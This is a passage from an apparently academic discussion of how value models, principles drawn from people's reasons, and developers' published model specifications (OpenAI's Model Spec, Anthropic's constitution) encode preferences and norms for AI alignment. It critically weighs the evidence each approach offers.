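Edelman and colleagues think that neither rankings nor plain text represent values well enough. A "thick" model of value places limits on what can count as a value or a norm, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence. They describe four kinds of limit, which a model can combine:

- The value must have the right content or form. For example, it may have to be part of living well, which excludes getting rich as a means to something else.
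- It must be connected to real practice, such as a norm that a community actually accepts.
- It must pass a basic test, such as being justifiable to other people.
- It must improve on the value it replaces, for instance by correcting an omission.

Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method some of them helped create. Participants discuss a difficult case with a language model, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response. Some participants first said ChatGPT should cite the Bible against abortion, but on reflection mentioned considerations such as whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. The method records these considerations as values.

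Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. An algorithm uses the graph of these judgments to find the values the group regards as wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

The method does find common ground in a dispute that began with opposing slogans. But it also brings back pairwise comparisons, since "wiser than" orders values roughly as "better than" orders outputs. These comparisons are an improvement because they apply only to a particular situation and come with reasons. They could still form a cycle or leave gaps, in which case the algorithm must choose a winner some other way. The winning value also does not determine what the assistant should write. Human or AI annotators could use it to select a response, but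 that requires another set of judgments about outputs.

The fairness finding shows how people regard the procedure, but it does not show that the resulting assistant gives better advice. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

### Principles from people's own reasons

Bell and colleagues tested a simpler way to keep reasons in the data. An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, asks a language model to guess principles that would explain people's choices. Bell and colleagues instead used the reasons that annotators gave. They also used a survey in which people described, before using any model, how AI should behave in general. Their procedure has four steps:

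1. A language model rewrites each reason or survey answer as one or more general principles.
2. An algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises the most typical principles in each group.
4. The procedure scores the summaries and keeps the best five from each source.

A principle based on annotators' reasons is scored by how well it predicts which answer people preferred in the comparisons where it is relevant. A principle based on the survey is scored by how closely the statements behind it resemble each other, which Bell and colleagues treat as a rough sign of consensus.

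They showed 51 people the resulting list of ten principles alongside ten from the earlier method. 41 people preferred the new list for their own use, and 10 preferred the old one. On moral grounding, 43 favored the new list, 2 favored the old one, and 6 rated them equally. The advantage disappeared when another 50 people rated principles from both lists one at a time. The old principles had slightly higher average ratings on every measure, although most of the differences were not statistically significant.

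Bell and colleagues infer that a set of principles has value beyond that of its individual principles. This may be true, but the comparison does not show that using people's reasons helped, because the new list also drew on the survey. Fairness came up in 11.5% of survey responses, compared with 0.7% of the annotators' reasons, and all 70 of the participants' comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new list. The survey may account for most of the result. A clearer test would compare principles derived from the same choices with and without the reasons.

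Bell and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each list and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They judged that 11% of the answers from the model with the new principles contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37% for the other model. The two models scored nearly the same on general knowledge and social bias. This suggests that the choice of principles can affect behaviour, although the survey is again a likely reason for the difference.

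This method brings back a ranking at two points. The scoring step favours principles that predict pairwise choices, so a sound principle that annotators often ignored would score badly. For the final training, a language model compared answers using the principles, and Bell and colleagues used DPO to train on those comparisons. People can read and challenge the principles, unlike a reward model's weights, but the trained model still learned from an implicit score for each answer.

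### What developers' specifications appeal to

AI developers' published guidelines for model behavior combine preferences and norms. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out a chain of command. Users can change many defaults, such as tone, so their preferences decide those matters within limits set by OpenAI and the application's developer. Some rules apply whatever anyone prefers. Under the spec, models also should not flatter users, even though a user might rate a flattering answer highly.

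Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models should consider a person's immediate desires and deeper goals, but also her autonomy and wellbeing. A user's reliance on the model is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection, which is an appeal to idealised preferences. Safety and ethics generally take priority over helpfulness, and a few prohibitions are absolute.

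In both documents, a user's preferences mainly guide how the model helps her, and norms limit what it may do. This is close to the role-based view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. But a company writes each document, so neither meets their further condition that the people affected should agree on the norms.

An absolute prohibition rules out some answers without ranking the rest, and a chain of command ranks instructions instead of outputs. But most everyday decisions require the model to weigh considerations, and the text often doesn't determine the result. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a model instructed to be helpful when a student asks for answers to a take-home exam. The model could provide the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without solving the problems. If the developer has raters choose among these responses and fits a reward to their choices,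 the developer is again using a single score to weigh the norms.
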